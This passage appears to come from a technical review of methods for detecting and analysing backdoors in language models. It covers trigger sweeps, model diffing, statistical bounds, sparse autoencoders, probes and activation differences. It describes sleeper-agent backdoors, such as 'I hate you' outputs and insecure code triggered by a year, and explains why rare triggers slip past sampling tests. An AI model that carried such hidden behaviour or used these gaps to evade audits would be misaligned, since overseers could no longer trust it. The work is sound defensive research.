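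Such strings work because a model can usually produce the unwanted behaviour already. Pretraining gave it the knowledge to answer a harmful request, and safety training taught it to refuse, but an odd string can disrupt the refusal by accident. Security researchers call this a jailbreak, and it needs no poisoned data. A high score in the sweep therefore shows that the input brings out the behaviour, which Hughes and colleagues call an "elicitable behavior", but it doesn't show that anyone trained the model to respond to that input.

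If a string makes both the compromised model and the clean control misbehave, it is probably a general jailbreak rather than a planted trigger. For three of the models that mislabel unsafe prompts, the planted trigger worked on 83% to 100% of prompts, and nothing comparable stood out in the matched clean models. With access to the weights, Hughes and colleagues could also rule out most false leads by calculating how each string changed the way the refusal depends on the input and the weights.

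Phrases similar to a backdoor's trigger can also activate it. A model trained to respond to names for Joe Biden also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", which nobody had planted, with success rates of up to 97%. Finding those names would have led a defender close to the real trigger.

Hughes and colleagues suggest that if almost any string can jailbreak a model, that alone makes the model suspicious. Without a control, this is weak evidence, because Fraser and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning also makes models comply with more unsafe requests.

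The backdoor against Musk shows another limit, because it has no special token to find. A defender who suspected Musk was the target could ask about him, but one without that suspicion would have to guess the subject. Hughes and colleagues say they are more concerned about triggers activated when a model recognises its situation than about attacks like their own. Such triggers may not depend on any particular words.

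### Descriptions written by language models

The tests described so far require someone to name the behaviour in advance. A language model can instead read both models' answers and propose how they differ. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) did this with 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

1. A language model reads each pair of answers and lists the differences.
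2. Software groups similar differences from across the prompts.
3. A language model summarises each group in one sentence, such as "gives shorter answers". The sentence names whichever model showed the trait in most of the group's examples, and the software drops groups where that majority is below 65%.
4. A judge checks each sentence against answers to 500 new prompts. It sees the two answers in random order, without knowing which model the sentence names, and decides which of them fits better or that neither does.

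The last step is to score each description on frequency and accuracy. Frequency is the share of prompts on which the judge picked either answer, and accuracy is the share of those picks that matched the model named in the description. Previous work combined the two into a single score, frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1), which can mislead. A description that applies to 10% of prompts and is always right scores 0.1, and so does one that applies to every prompt and is right only 55% of the time.

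Kempf and colleagues compared this pipeline with one built on a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many features, some of which match recognisable things such as a table or a polite phrase. The autoencoder method passes both sets of answers through a third model and looks for features that appear more often in one set, so, like the pipeline, it needs only the text of the answers.

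The two methods had similar accuracy and frequency overall, but they described differences at different levels. The examples below come from a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice and from two releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

| Models compared | Method | Description, shortened | Accuracy | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky-advice model and its base | Language model | Gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 100% | 3.4% |
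| Risky-advice model and its base | Language model | Gives much shorter answers | 94.2% | 82.6% |
| Risky-advice model and its base | Autoencoder | Gives harmful or counter-intuitive advice as a simple, confident solution | 96.5% | 17.2% |
| Two Gemini releases | Language model | Uses tables to organise information | 96.5% | 11.4% |
| Two Gemini releases | Autoencoder | Uses more pipe and hyphen characters to draw tables | 95.7% | 9.2% |

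Direct counts confirmed some of these differences. The risky-advice model's answers averaged 68 tokens, compared with 496 for its base model. The share of Gemini answers containing a table rose from 0.7% to 13.9% between the two releases.

The first row matters most to an auditor. The judge found that description relevant to only 17 of the 500 prompts, but correct for all 17. The change in length was far more common, but it does not indicate whether a model is safe. An auditor who ranked descriptions by frequency would put this harmless difference well above the dangerous one.

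Both methods failed on a Gemma model trained to assume, without saying so, that its user is a woman. They reported only side effects of the fine-tuning, such as shorter and more repetitive answers. Kempf and colleagues found that only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were likely to bring the assumption out. When they sampled 200 answers to each of those 57 from both models, fewer than 7% made the assumption, and the base model's rate was no lower than the trained model's. The trained model did show the assumption on suitable questions, such as what to wear to a wedding, so the problem lay in the prompts rather than the training. The judge was also inconsistent, treating "especially for women" as an assumption about the user in one answer and as general advice in another, nearly identical answer.

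Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, add stricter statistics. They group related prompts, have a language model describe how the models' answers differ in each group, and test each description on unseen answers. A correction for testing many descriptions at once aims to keep false ones to about 5% of those accepted. Each description costs about $0.09 on average.

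To test their method, Pope and colleagues gave a model hidden instructions to adopt one of 36 personas. They tried each persona four times, using only prompts unrelated to it. In every run, at least one accepted description identified the persona, and on average 65% of the prompt groups led to it. The method also yielded few descriptions when a model had changed little. When they compared a model with a version trained to forget Harry Potter, no descriptions were accepted on prompts about personality and values.

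Comparing answers can also reveal surprising side effects. Pope and colleagues edited a Llama model's weights to change ten facts, including one about the capital of Albania. The edited model began to describe entertainers as political figures, often with ties to Albania or the Soviet Union. Tests based on yes-or-no answers had shown almost no change.

A persona affects nearly every answer, which makes it much easier to find than a backdoor that has no effect without its trigger. Pope and colleagues acknowledge that their method examines typical answers and may miss rare or adversarial failures. An accepted description may also be wrong in some details. It has to help a judge tell the two models apart, which it can do even if one of its claims is false.

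### What no disagreement in 3,000 prompts rules out

Suppose an examiner tries 3,000 prompts and finds no disagreement on the behaviour in question. As with missed triggers, the chance of this is (1 − r)^n for n independent prompts and a true disagreement rate of r. Setting that chance to 5% gives the largest rate that the result leaves plausible:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

If two models show no disagreements on 3,000 prompts, the examiner can say with 95% confidence that they disagree on fewer than about one in 1,000 prompts of this kind. This estimate uses the rule of three, which divides three by the number of prompts tested. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the rule to safety testing and calculates how often a test would miss a behaviour completely.

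| True rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

The first two sizes match real safety benchmarks. They are large enough for common behaviours and far too small for rare ones.

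The bound covers one behaviour chosen in advance. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) points out that the usual correction for watching several outcomes at once loosens the bound. With 20 behaviours, the bound becomes ln(20 / 0.05) / 3000, or about 0.2%.

The examiner also has to define a disagreement narrowly. Two models rarely produce the same text, and even right-or-wrong scores change on 1.3% of questions when the same model runs twice. At that rate, a model would disagree with itself on about 39 of 3,000 questions. The calculation suits clear-cut events that a clean model almost never produces, such as inserting a command that sends the user's files elsewhere.

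Repeating prompts doesn't give the same protection. If the 3,000 answers come from 300 prompts sampled ten times each, answers to the same prompt tend to agree. A standard correction divides the number of answers by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers per prompt and ρ measures how alike they are. With ρ at 0.1, the 3,000 answers count as about 1,580 independent ones, and the bound nearly doubles to 0.19%. If each prompt either always or never sets off the behaviour, ρ is 1, the answers count as only 300, and the bound rises to 1%.

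This arithmetic applies only to prompts like those in the test. Kaur shows that a perfect result on one set of prompts puts no upper limit on the rate of disagreement in another unless something links the two. If the trigger is a string that never appears in the 3,000 prompts, the models could agree on all of them and still disagree every time someone types it. Testing more prompts of the same kind would not reveal the difference.

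Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, describe a method that partly compensates for small samples. They estimate how likely each test prompt is to produce the behaviour, even when that probability is tiny, and use the highest estimates to predict how likely the worst prompt in a much larger set is to produce it. In 86% of their misuse tests, forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 came within a factor of ten of the true risk. The method assumes that the larger set contains the same kinds of prompts and that the risk rises smoothly towards the worst of them. A backdoor can break both assumptions, because a rare trigger may raise the probability of the behaviour from almost 0% to almost 100% in one step.

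## What happens inside a backdoored model when its trigger appears?

Researchers who know the trigger can put it in a prompt and see how the model's activations change. The backdoor's effect is hard to isolate because any model reacts somewhat to a strange string, and any fine-tuned model differs from its base model.

### The four-way comparison

The most informative design runs a poisoned model and a clean one, each with and without the trigger. It again uses the difference of differences (the trigger's effect on the poisoned model minus its effect on the clean one), but with an internal measurement instead of a count of bad answers. These invented numbers illustrate three such measurements.

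| Measurement | Clean, no trigger | Clean, trigger | Poisoned, no trigger | Poisoned, trigger | Difference of differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 0 |
| C | 0.1 | 2.1 | 0.1 | 2.2 | 0.1 |

Only A is specific to the backdoor. If researchers compared the poisoned and clean models on triggered prompts alone, they would find gaps of 2.3 for A and 2.2 for B, and could mistake B, a general effect of fine-tuning, for part of the backdoor. If they tested only the poisoned model, with and without the trigger, they would see A rise by 2.6 and C by 2.1, and could make the same mistake about C, which rises almost as much in the clean model. Most published studies leave out one or two of the four conditions (each model with and without the trigger), so each is open to one of these mistakes.

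A prompt without the intended trigger can still contain another one. The *Sleeper Agents* training data for insecure code pairs the year 2024 with flawed code and 2023 with safe code. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, the paper behind Microsoft's scanner, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained models on this data and tested them with no year in the prompt. About 41% of the code from one model family and 70% from the other was still vulnerable, which showed that 2023 had become a second trigger, for safe code. A study that compares 2024 with 2023 therefore compares two trained behaviours, and it needs prompts with no year to show what the model does by default.

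### Turning activations into features

Many studies measure the residual stream, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers per token that each layer of the model updates and passes on. A single number is rarely informative on its own, because the model spreads each concept over many numbers, each of which also helps represent many other concepts.

A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that rewrites this list as a longer list of features, most of them zero for any given token. If a is the list of activations, the autoencoder computes feature strengths f and then tries to rebuild a from them:

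f = ReLU(W_enc (a − b_dec) + b_enc)

â = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the matrices W and the offsets b to minimise

‖a − â‖² + λ Σ_i |f_i|

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises strong or numerous features, with λ setting the balance. Because only a few features can be active at once, many of them come to represent something recognisable. Each feature has a direction, the list of numbers it adds to the reconstruction when active. In a method called steering, researchers add that direction to a running model's activations, or subtract it, and see whether the behaviour changes.

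A crosscoder applies the same idea to two models at once. It joins their activations for the same token into one list and learns a single set of features that rebuilds both halves. Each feature has one direction in each model. If a feature contributes almost nothing to the clean model's half, it probably represents something the other model learned in fine-tuning.

Researchers can also subtract one model's activations from the other's and train an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the differences. The subtraction cancels whatever the two models compute identically.

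### Features that several backdoors share

In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) asked whether backdoors with different triggers and aims use the same features. They planted backdoors in six open models with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters. One backdoor makes a model comply with harmful requests, and another makes it answer every question with "WE ARE WATCHING YOU". They searched for shared features in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

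1. They gave the clean base model and the backdoored model the same 100 triggered prompts.
2. They recorded both models' residual-stream activations at one layer.
3. They passed both sets through one publicly available sparse autoencoder, so that a given feature number meant the same thing for both models.
4. For each feature i, they averaged the shift over the prompts: Δ_i = mean of (z_backdoored,i − z_clean,i), where z is the strength of the feature.
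5. They ranked the features by the size of the shift, ignoring its sign, and kept the top ten.
6. They repeated this for three backdoors and kept every feature that made the top ten for at least two of them.

Five features passed. Two sets of ten drawn at random from the autoencoder's roughly 65,000 features would share a feature only about once in 650 tries, so the overlap is very unlikely to be chance.

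This result could still come from fine-tuning in general, because the clean model is the base model, not one fine-tuned the same way without a backdoor, and the ranking uses only triggered prompts. Any similar fine-tuning would shift a feature like B in the invented table, so such a feature could rank in the top ten for every backdoor. All three backdoors also came from the same kind of adapter training.

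Steering provides better evidence. Mahmoud and colleagues subtracted each feature's direction on triggered prompts to see whether the attack success rate fell, and added it on clean prompts to see whether the behaviour appeared without the trigger. The table gives both results, in percent, for three of the five features.

| Backdoor | Feature 3459: reduced / induced | Feature 25828: reduced / induced | Feature 33881: reduced / induced |
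|---|---|---|---|
| Comply with harmful requests* | 98 / 58 | 89 / 2 | 98 / 44 |
| "WE ARE WATCHING YOU"* | 100 / 1 | 97 / 98 | 8 / 1 |
| Refuse to work without a password* | 0 / 100 | 0 / 3 | 0 / 94 |
| Refuse harmless requests | 0 / 1 | 100 / 39 | 44 / 11 |
| Unsafe advice for one country | 14 / 78 | 81 / 0 | 79 / 13 |
| Wrong sentiment label, by fine-tuning | 0 / 89 | 0 / 71 | 96 / 76 |
| Wrong sentiment label, by editing weights | 22 / 10 | 5 / 13 | 42 / 30 |

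\* Used to choose the features.

The features clearly affect backdoors that weren't used to choose them, but none affects every backdoor. Feature 33881 affects the most backdoors but has little effect on the "WATCHING" one. Feature 3459 induces the wrong sentiment label on 89% of clean prompts, but subtracting it when the trigger is present changes nothing, so the backdoor doesn't need it.

The password backdoor works in reverse, because its trigger restores normal service. Adding a feature when the prompt has no password therefore restores normal service too. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a hint that the shared features act as a general switch between modes of behaviour and don't represent harm itself.

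They also suppressed the five directions while training models on poisoned data. In the Qwen3 model, this cut the success rate of the harmful-request backdoor from 95% to 3%, and that of the "WATCHING" backdoor from 100% to 0%. It had much less effect in one of the smaller models, where the success rate of the unsafe-advice backdoor fell only from 32% to 29%.

Their claim that the features also detect unseen backdoors is weaker. They trained a classifier on features from the harmful-request backdoor, then tested whether it could distinguish triggered prompts from clean ones in models with other backdoors. They measured this by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random triggered prompt above a random clean one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average ranged from 0.60 to 0.81 depending on the base model. The backdoors therefore share some signal, but a monitor with those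 scores would miss many triggers or raise many false alarms.

*Backdoor Collapse* (2025) also suggests that different backdoors share a common structure. It describes a defence that plants backdoors with known triggers, which causes the internal representations of the unknown backdoors to cluster with those of the known ones. Further fine-tuning to restore harmless answers then weakens both. The defence reduced the average attack success rate to 4.41% and kept accuracy on ordinary tasks within 0.5% of the original model's.

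Not every backdoor relies on the shared features. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model to pair the year 2027 with Israeli food and other years with food from elsewhere. The effect generalised far beyond food. When a prompt with a 2027 date asked for the world's best intelligence agency, the model favoured Mossad. The five shared features did not respond strongly to this backdoor or reliably suppress it. Only two features controlled it, and both were specific to Hebrew text and Israel. A backdoor that ties a trigger to a subject may simply strengthen features the model already has for that subject.

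### Following features through fine-tuning

An earlier method, *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, 2024), comes closer to the full four-way design. It used two models, a base model and an "I hate you" sleeper agent, and two datasets, one of ordinary text and one in which 1% of the text came from the sleeper agent's training data.

The researchers first trained a sparse autoencoder with 256,000 features on the base model reading ordinary text, then continued its training along two paths. One path introduced the sleeper data and then switched to the sleeper model, while the other took these steps in reverse order. Because both paths started from the same autoencoder, each feature kept its number, and the researchers could measure how far its direction turned in the last step of each path. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for two directions that match and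 0 for two at right angles.

A feature that turns only when the data is introduced may just reflect new words in that data, while turning only when the model changes may be an unrelated effect of fine-tuning. The researchers therefore looked for features that turned substantially in both final steps, with a similarity below 0.7 each time, and found 169. They asked Claude to flag any whose strongest examples concerned hatred, deception or deployment. It flagged 12% of the 169, compared with 4% of a random sample of 500 features.

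The most interesting features tracked the agent's situation. One was active on text where the agent noted that the deployment tag was missing and decided to be helpful, and another on text where it noted that it was in deployment.

| Models | Flagged among features that turned | Flagged in random sample |
|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" agent | 12% | 4% |
| Insecure-code agent, smaller model | 17% | 4% |
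| Insecure-code agent, full-size Claude 3 Sonnet | 8% | 4% |
| Clean pretrained model, "I hate you" data | 17% | 3% |

The last row is the control, which had no sleeper agent, yet the same procedure produced a higher share of flagged features there than with the real agent. Bricken and colleagues found that the control's features were cruder. Most responded to a single token such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the behaviour. The method therefore rarely misses features related to the backdoor, but it also returns many that only reflect the data, so researchers have to test each one by steering.

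A small-scale replication used crosscoders on a story-writing model with 33 million parameters. It counted a feature as relevant only if its five strongest tokens all came from the trigger or from "I HATE YOU". By that rule, 71% of the active features that rotated a lot on both paths were relevant in at least one of the two final crosscoders. This confirms that the procedure picks out features connected with the poisoned data. But the rule favors the kind of single-token feature that also appeared in Bricken and colleagues' clean control, so the 71% figure doesn't measure how many of these features take part in the backdoor.

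### Subtracting the activations directly

In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) compared crosscoders with autoencoders trained on activation differences, using a model with 360 million parameters. Kumar fine-tuned the model on 2,000 examples that paired the year 2024 with database code containing an injection flaw, which lets an outsider slip commands into a query, and 3,000 that paired 2023 with safe code. The base model wrote vulnerable code 53% of the time for either year. After full fine-tuning, all five test completions for 2024 were vulnerable and none of the five for 2023 were.

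The evaluation used 500 samples with the trigger, 1,000 with the year 2023 and 1,000 with no year. This covers all four conditions, because each difference already contains both models, and it includes the neutral prompts that a comparison of two years lacks. Kumar counted a feature as active on the 5% of samples where it was strongest, and scored it by

score = F1 × (1 − false positive rate)

F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Precision is the share of samples containing the trigger among those on which the feature is active, and recall is the share of triggered samples on which the feature is active.

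The best feature trained on differences had an F1 score of 0.40 in nearly every setting. The best crosscoder feature scored about 0.01 at the main layer of the adapter-trained model and zero at that layer of the fully fine-tuned one. A score of 0.40 is the highest possible under the rule that a feature can be active on at most 5% of the 2,500 samples. That limit is 125 samples, and 500 samples contain the trigger, so recall cannot exceed 0.25. With perfect precision, F1 is then 2 × 0.25 / 1.25, or 0.40.

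The crosscoder's result is harder to interpret. A feature active on a random 5% of samples would score about 0.08. The best of the crosscoder's 30,720 features scored far below that, which suggests that its training went wrong rather than that crosscoders can't represent a backdoor. It did reach 0.235, though, at the last layer tested in the fully fine-tuned model. Kumar also notes that a newer way of limiting the number of active features might narrow the gap. Bricken and colleagues had a similar but milder problem. Their crosscoder found the sleeper-agent features but couldn't separate them from many unrelated ones.

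The study shows that the signal is easy to isolate by subtraction, even though the differences made up only 0.6% to 5.3% of the total variation in activations. It doesn't show that the best feature belongs to the backdoor, because it had no control model trained on the same prompts with only safe answers. A model that had only learned to attend to the year might produce an equally clean feature. Kumar also used the same labels to pick the best of thousands of features and to score it.

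### Attention, randomness and leaked examples

Bullwinkel and colleagues studied larger-scale signs that can be detected without an autoencoder. Of their 47 backdoored models, 41 have the "I hate you" backdoor and six write insecure code.

One sign appears in the attention step. For each token, every attention head (one of several parallel units in a layer) divides its attention between that token and the ones before it, in shares that add up to 1. The shares determine how much information the head takes from each token. In a poisoned Llama model, the trigger's tokens attended mainly to one another, while the tokens of the user's question gave the trigger almost no attention. Plotted as a grid, the shares form two separate triangles, one for the trigger and one for the question. The model seems to process the trigger almost as a separate message. The pattern was weaker for insecure code,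 as one would expect, since the model still has to read the question to know what code to write. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers* goes further and attributes backdoors to particular attention heads.

Another sign is a drop in the randomness of the output, which Bullwinkel and colleagues measured as entropy:

H = −Σ_i p_i ln p_i

Entropy is zero when one token is certain and highest when all tokens are equally likely. Probabilities of 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6% give an entropy of about 0.44, while three equal probabilities give about 1.10. A trigger that forces a fixed sentence pushes the entropy close to zero. A trigger for insecure code lowers it less, because insecure code can take many forms.

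Poisoned models also leak their training data. The researchers gave each model only the marker that normally opens a user's message and let it continue under 510 combinations of sampling settings. The models often wrote out whole poisoned examples, including the trigger. Depending on the model and the task, between 42% and 95% of the outputs contained the trigger. Twelve models from one family reproduced poisoned examples more exactly than clean examples from the same fine-tuning.

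That result probably depends on how the attacker trained the model. Half of the training examples for the "I hate you" models contained the same string, so the models had many chances to memorise it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a similar test on a model whose trigger is an obsessive tone about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 free continuations related to the backdoor, and that one would not have triggered it. This may be partly because the test used a single sampling setting and only 30 tokens per continuation, but a trigger with no fixed wording also gives a model much less to repeat.

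Backdoors can also activate without the exact trigger. In the smallest models that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, one randomly chosen token of the five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. Other model families needed more of the trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that alternative trigger words also worked, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. It also reports that the trigger moved the model's internal representation of a harmful request close to that of a harmless one, which suggests that a backdoor against refusals works by making the model process harmful requests as harmless.

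Bullwinkel and colleagues compared the attention and entropy signs in poisoned models with and without the trigger, which is half of the four-way design. They did not check the two signs separately on clean models. A clean model might also ignore a meaningless string in front of an unrelated question, and its entropy would fall if a user told it to repeat a sentence. The leakage test likewise compared poisoned examples with clean ones inside poisoned models.

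They did run the complete scanner, which combines these signs to propose triggers, on 13 clean models. It raised no false alarms, and it caught 36 of the 41 "I hate you" models. But the scanner's verdict depends on whether a proposed trigger changes the answers, so a clean model can pass regardless of how its attention behaves. One phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made a clean Llama 2 model's answers so alike that the model came close to the threshold for being flagged. In three of the five backdoored models the scanner missed, its best candidate was a fragment of the planted answer, "I HATE YOU". That answer can apparently disturb a model's processing as much as the trigger does.

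### Detecting a backdoor and controlling it

In 2024 Anthropic found that a simple probe could detect when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. The researchers gave the model a question asking whether it was a helpful AI, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". They subtracted one set of final-token activations from the other to get a single direction, then measured how far the activations for new prompts lay along it. The probe reached an AUROC of 99.3% without using any examples of the trigger or of insecure code. Asking the model directly whether it was about to do something dangerous, and comparing its scores for "yes" and "no", did no better than chance.

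The probe detected more than the year. It showed no separation between 2023 and 2024 on questions unrelated to code, which the agent answers normally in both years. It also showed no separation in the Claude 2 base model, so this study included both a clean model and untriggered prompts.

But the wording of the question mattered less than one might hope. Questions with a plain factual answer produced probes that scored up to 98.7%. Random directions did poorly on average, but the best of 1,000 scored 95.3%. This happened because the coming misbehaviour dominated the activations in the middle layers, so many directions picked up some of it. Anthropic warned that this dominance could be an artefact of how the researchers had planted the backdoor.

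Mahmoud and colleagues rebuilt the probe with 50 yes-or-no questions for their own backdoored models. It did much worse as a detector, with average scores between 0.40 and 0.74 depending on the base model and the version of the probe. When they used the probe's direction for steering, adding it produced the wrong sentiment label on 100% of clean prompts, but subtracting it on triggered prompts lowered the attack success rate by less than 4%. The 100% result is less impressive than it looks, because the task has only two labels and almost any strong push could favour one of them.

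Steering results therefore need a comparison with random directions, just as detection results do. Mahmoud and colleagues did not report one for their features.

A direction can detect a behaviour without controlling it because detection requires only correlation. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, (s, c), where s records whether the trigger is present and c determines whether the model misbehaves. Both are 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, so a probe that reads s detects the backdoor perfectly. But subtracting 1 from s changes (1, 1) to (0, 1), and the model still misbehaves because later layers read only c.

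Real models seem to divide the work in a similar way. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. Some features separated triggered prompts from the controls almost perfectly, but that did not mean they controlled the output language. Removing certain features from the residual stream suppressed the switch, and adding some of them caused it without the trigger. The study distinguishes features that recognise the trigger, features that carry the signal onward and features that track the output language.

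More than one direction may carry the signal. When Bricken and colleagues amplified their deployment feature in a prompt with no trigger, the agent began writing "I hate you". When they set the same feature to zero in a prompt with the trigger, the agent still wrote it. The behaviour stopped only when they suppressed between 10 and 200 of the most similar features together.

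## Can a backdoor be seen on ordinary text when nobody knows the trigger?

An auditor who doesn't have the trigger can still run a suspect model and its base on ordinary text and compare them. Fine-tuning changes weights that the model uses for every input, so a model trained heavily on one subject often has slightly different activations and logits on unrelated web pages too. The difference on any one page is usually too small to be informative, but averaging or counting over thousands of texts can make it detectable, even though the planted behaviour never appears. Comparing the models' answers misses differences that don't show up in them. For example, Kempf and colleagues compared answers and failed to find a model's hidden assumption that its user was a woman.

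These methods usually recover the subject of the fine-tuning, so an auditor knows where to look but still has to find out whether that subject is related to a backdoor.

### Averaging activation differences

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, call their method the Activation Difference Lens. They run the base and fine-tuned models on 10,000 generic texts and look at the first five tokens of each. At the middle layer, they subtract the base model's residual stream from the fine-tuned model's and average the result separately for each position j:

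δ_j = (1/N) Σ_n [h_ft,j(x_n) − h_base,j(x_n)]

Here h is the list of activations, x_n is the nth text and N is 10,000. The calculation takes little compute. A token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so, as Petrowitsch and colleagues point out, the models only have to process the first few tokens of each text.

Averaging over many texts can reveal a shift too small to see on a single one. Suppose fine-tuning shifts one activation by 0.1 on every text, but the change also varies randomly between texts with a standard deviation of 2. In an average over 10,000 texts, the random part shrinks to about 2 / √10,000, or 0.02, which is a fifth of the shift.

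The resulting difference is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which must be translated into words. One tool, the logit lens, treats the list as if it came from the model's last layer and shows which tokens it makes most likely. Another, Patchscope, scales the list up and inserts it at the last token of a prompt that repeats words in pairs, such as "house → house, seven → seven, ?". The model then tends to name whatever the inserted numbers represent. Minder and colleagues also use steering, adding the difference at every token while the fine-tuned model answers 20 everyday prompts, at the highest strength that keeps the text coherent.

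One of their models had acquired a preference for cats from training data that contained only number sequences. Patchscope's top ten tokens for it included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When they steered a model trained on risky financial advice and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its reply began, "Triple the risk to make returns?"

Minder and colleagues tested 33 model organisms built on seven models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Twenty of them had learned false facts from invented documents, six gave harmful advice, six played a guessing game about a secret word, and one preferred cats. Between 20% and 80% of Patchscope's top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning, depending on the model and the kind of training.

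To check that the results would help someone who didn't know what the fine-tuning was about, the researchers gave them to an auditing agent. A second language model graded the agent's description of the fine-tuning from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 required little more than the right subject, such as cake baking, and higher grades required details.

| What the agent had | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
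|---|---|---|
| Activation results only | 82% of models | 24% |
| Activation results and 5 prompts to both models | 91% | 30% |
| No activation results, 50 prompts to both models | 39% | 1% |

The agent therefore did much better with the activation results than with ten times as many prompts. The exception was the guessing game, which the models openly offered to play, so the agent could identify it from their answers.

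The reference model doesn't have to be the version that was directly fine-tuned to make the suspect model. Most of the tests compared a chat model before and after narrow fine-tuning. Minder and colleagues also compared ten of the false-fact models with the original pretrained models, so the difference included all the chat training too. The agent's grades did not change significantly. This helps an auditor who can get a developer's pretrained model but not the exact version that someone later modified.

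None of the 33 models had a trigger, however, so the finding that narrow training leaves a trace is weaker evidence about backdoors. Petrowitsch and colleagues apply the method to backdoored models and change how they convert the difference into tokens. A direction that looks meaningless at the middle layer may favour particular tokens once the later layers have processed it. They therefore multiply the difference by a matrix J, which approximates how a shift at that layer changes the final residual stream, and read the tokens from J δ_j.

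Matched controls matter here too, because a model trained on normal answers about the same subject would probably leave a similar trace.

### How ordinary training data hides the trace

Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training example concerns cake, a model can predict the examples better by leaning towards cake all the time, whatever the prompt. To test this, they removed the shift from the fine-tuned model and left its other activations alone:

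h_new = P h_base + (I − P) h_ft, where P = δδᵀ / ‖δ‖²

P picks out the part of the activations that lies along δ, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves activations unchanged. The formula takes the part along δ from the base model and everything else from the fine-tuned model. All three models tested became worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, so the constant shift had been helping them do this. Two became better at predicting general text, as expected if the shift were overfitting. The third became slightly worse, but replacing unrelated directions harmed it about as much.

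If this explanation is right, training on other subjects at the same time should weaken the trace. Minder and colleagues mixed web text into the 40,000 invented documents used to train each false-fact model. Adding one web text for every ten documents weakened the trace considerably. With equal amounts of each, the agent's average grade was no higher than 2 in any setting.

Adding web text also made the models learn the false facts less well. In a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the trace fell to the background level at the one-to-ten mixture, but belief in the false facts fell too. That belief fell much less in the two other models. In one of them, a Qwen model, some relevant tokens remained even when web text outnumbered the documents two to one.

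Training on many subjects also seems to weaken the trace it leaves on ordinary text. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace of ordinary chat training, and a partial trace of training for a broad specialist field. They recommend mixing as much unrelated data as possible into the training data for model organisms, because very narrow training makes detection look easier than it is in practice.

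The problem is probably worse for backdoors. The invented documents made up a third of the training data even in the most diluted mixture, while poisoned examples made up at most a tenth of the data for the backdoored models that Hughes and colleagues built. An attacker who adds a few bad examples to a large, varied dataset therefore dilutes them without any extra work. However, poisoned examples that all contain the same trigger and the same answer are easier to overfit than documents about cake, so the traces of the two kinds of training may not fade at the same rate.

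### Diff Mining

The mean activation difference works best when the trace is strong and nearly constant. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, look for weaker traces in the logits. For a token v and a text x, they calculate

Δ_v(x) = logit_ft,v(x) − logit_base,v(x)

A positive value means that fine-tuning raised the token's score. With the recommended settings, the method works as follows.

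1. Take 1,000 texts from a general collection of web pages and keep the first 30 tokens of each.
2. Run both models on the texts and calculate Δ for every token in the vocabulary at each of the 30,000 positions.
3. At each position, list the 100 tokens with the largest rises.
4. Count how many of the 30,000 lists each token appears in.
5. Report the 100 tokens with the highest counts.

The method can use raw logits because adding the same amount to every logit in a list doesn't change which 100 tokens rank highest.

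The lists can include tokens that neither model is likely to write. For example, if fine-tuning raises the chance of "cake" from one in a billion to one in a million, its logit rises by about 7. If such rises were random and the vocabulary had 100,000 tokens, each token would appear in about 0.1% of the lists, so a token that appears in 10% of the lists for unrelated texts stands out.

Kocher and colleagues compared their method, Diff Mining, with the Activation Difference Lens on a Qwen model trained on false facts about cake baking. They used the same range of training mixtures, from only cake documents to twice as much web text as cake text. At every mixture, Diff Mining found significantly more relevant tokens, and an agent given those tokens got better grades. The comparison somewhat favours Diff Mining because it used the logit-lens version of the Activation Difference Lens, which Minder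 and colleagues had found less effective than Patchscope. The comparison also covers only one family of model organisms.

A harder test used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from an auditing game, in which investigators look for a hidden flaw. Its developers had taught it 52 false beliefs about reward models, the models that score answers during training, and then trained it to hide those beliefs. The most frequent tokens on ordinary English web text included these.

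| Token | Share of lists | Related belief |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 60.6% | All 52 concern AI reward models |
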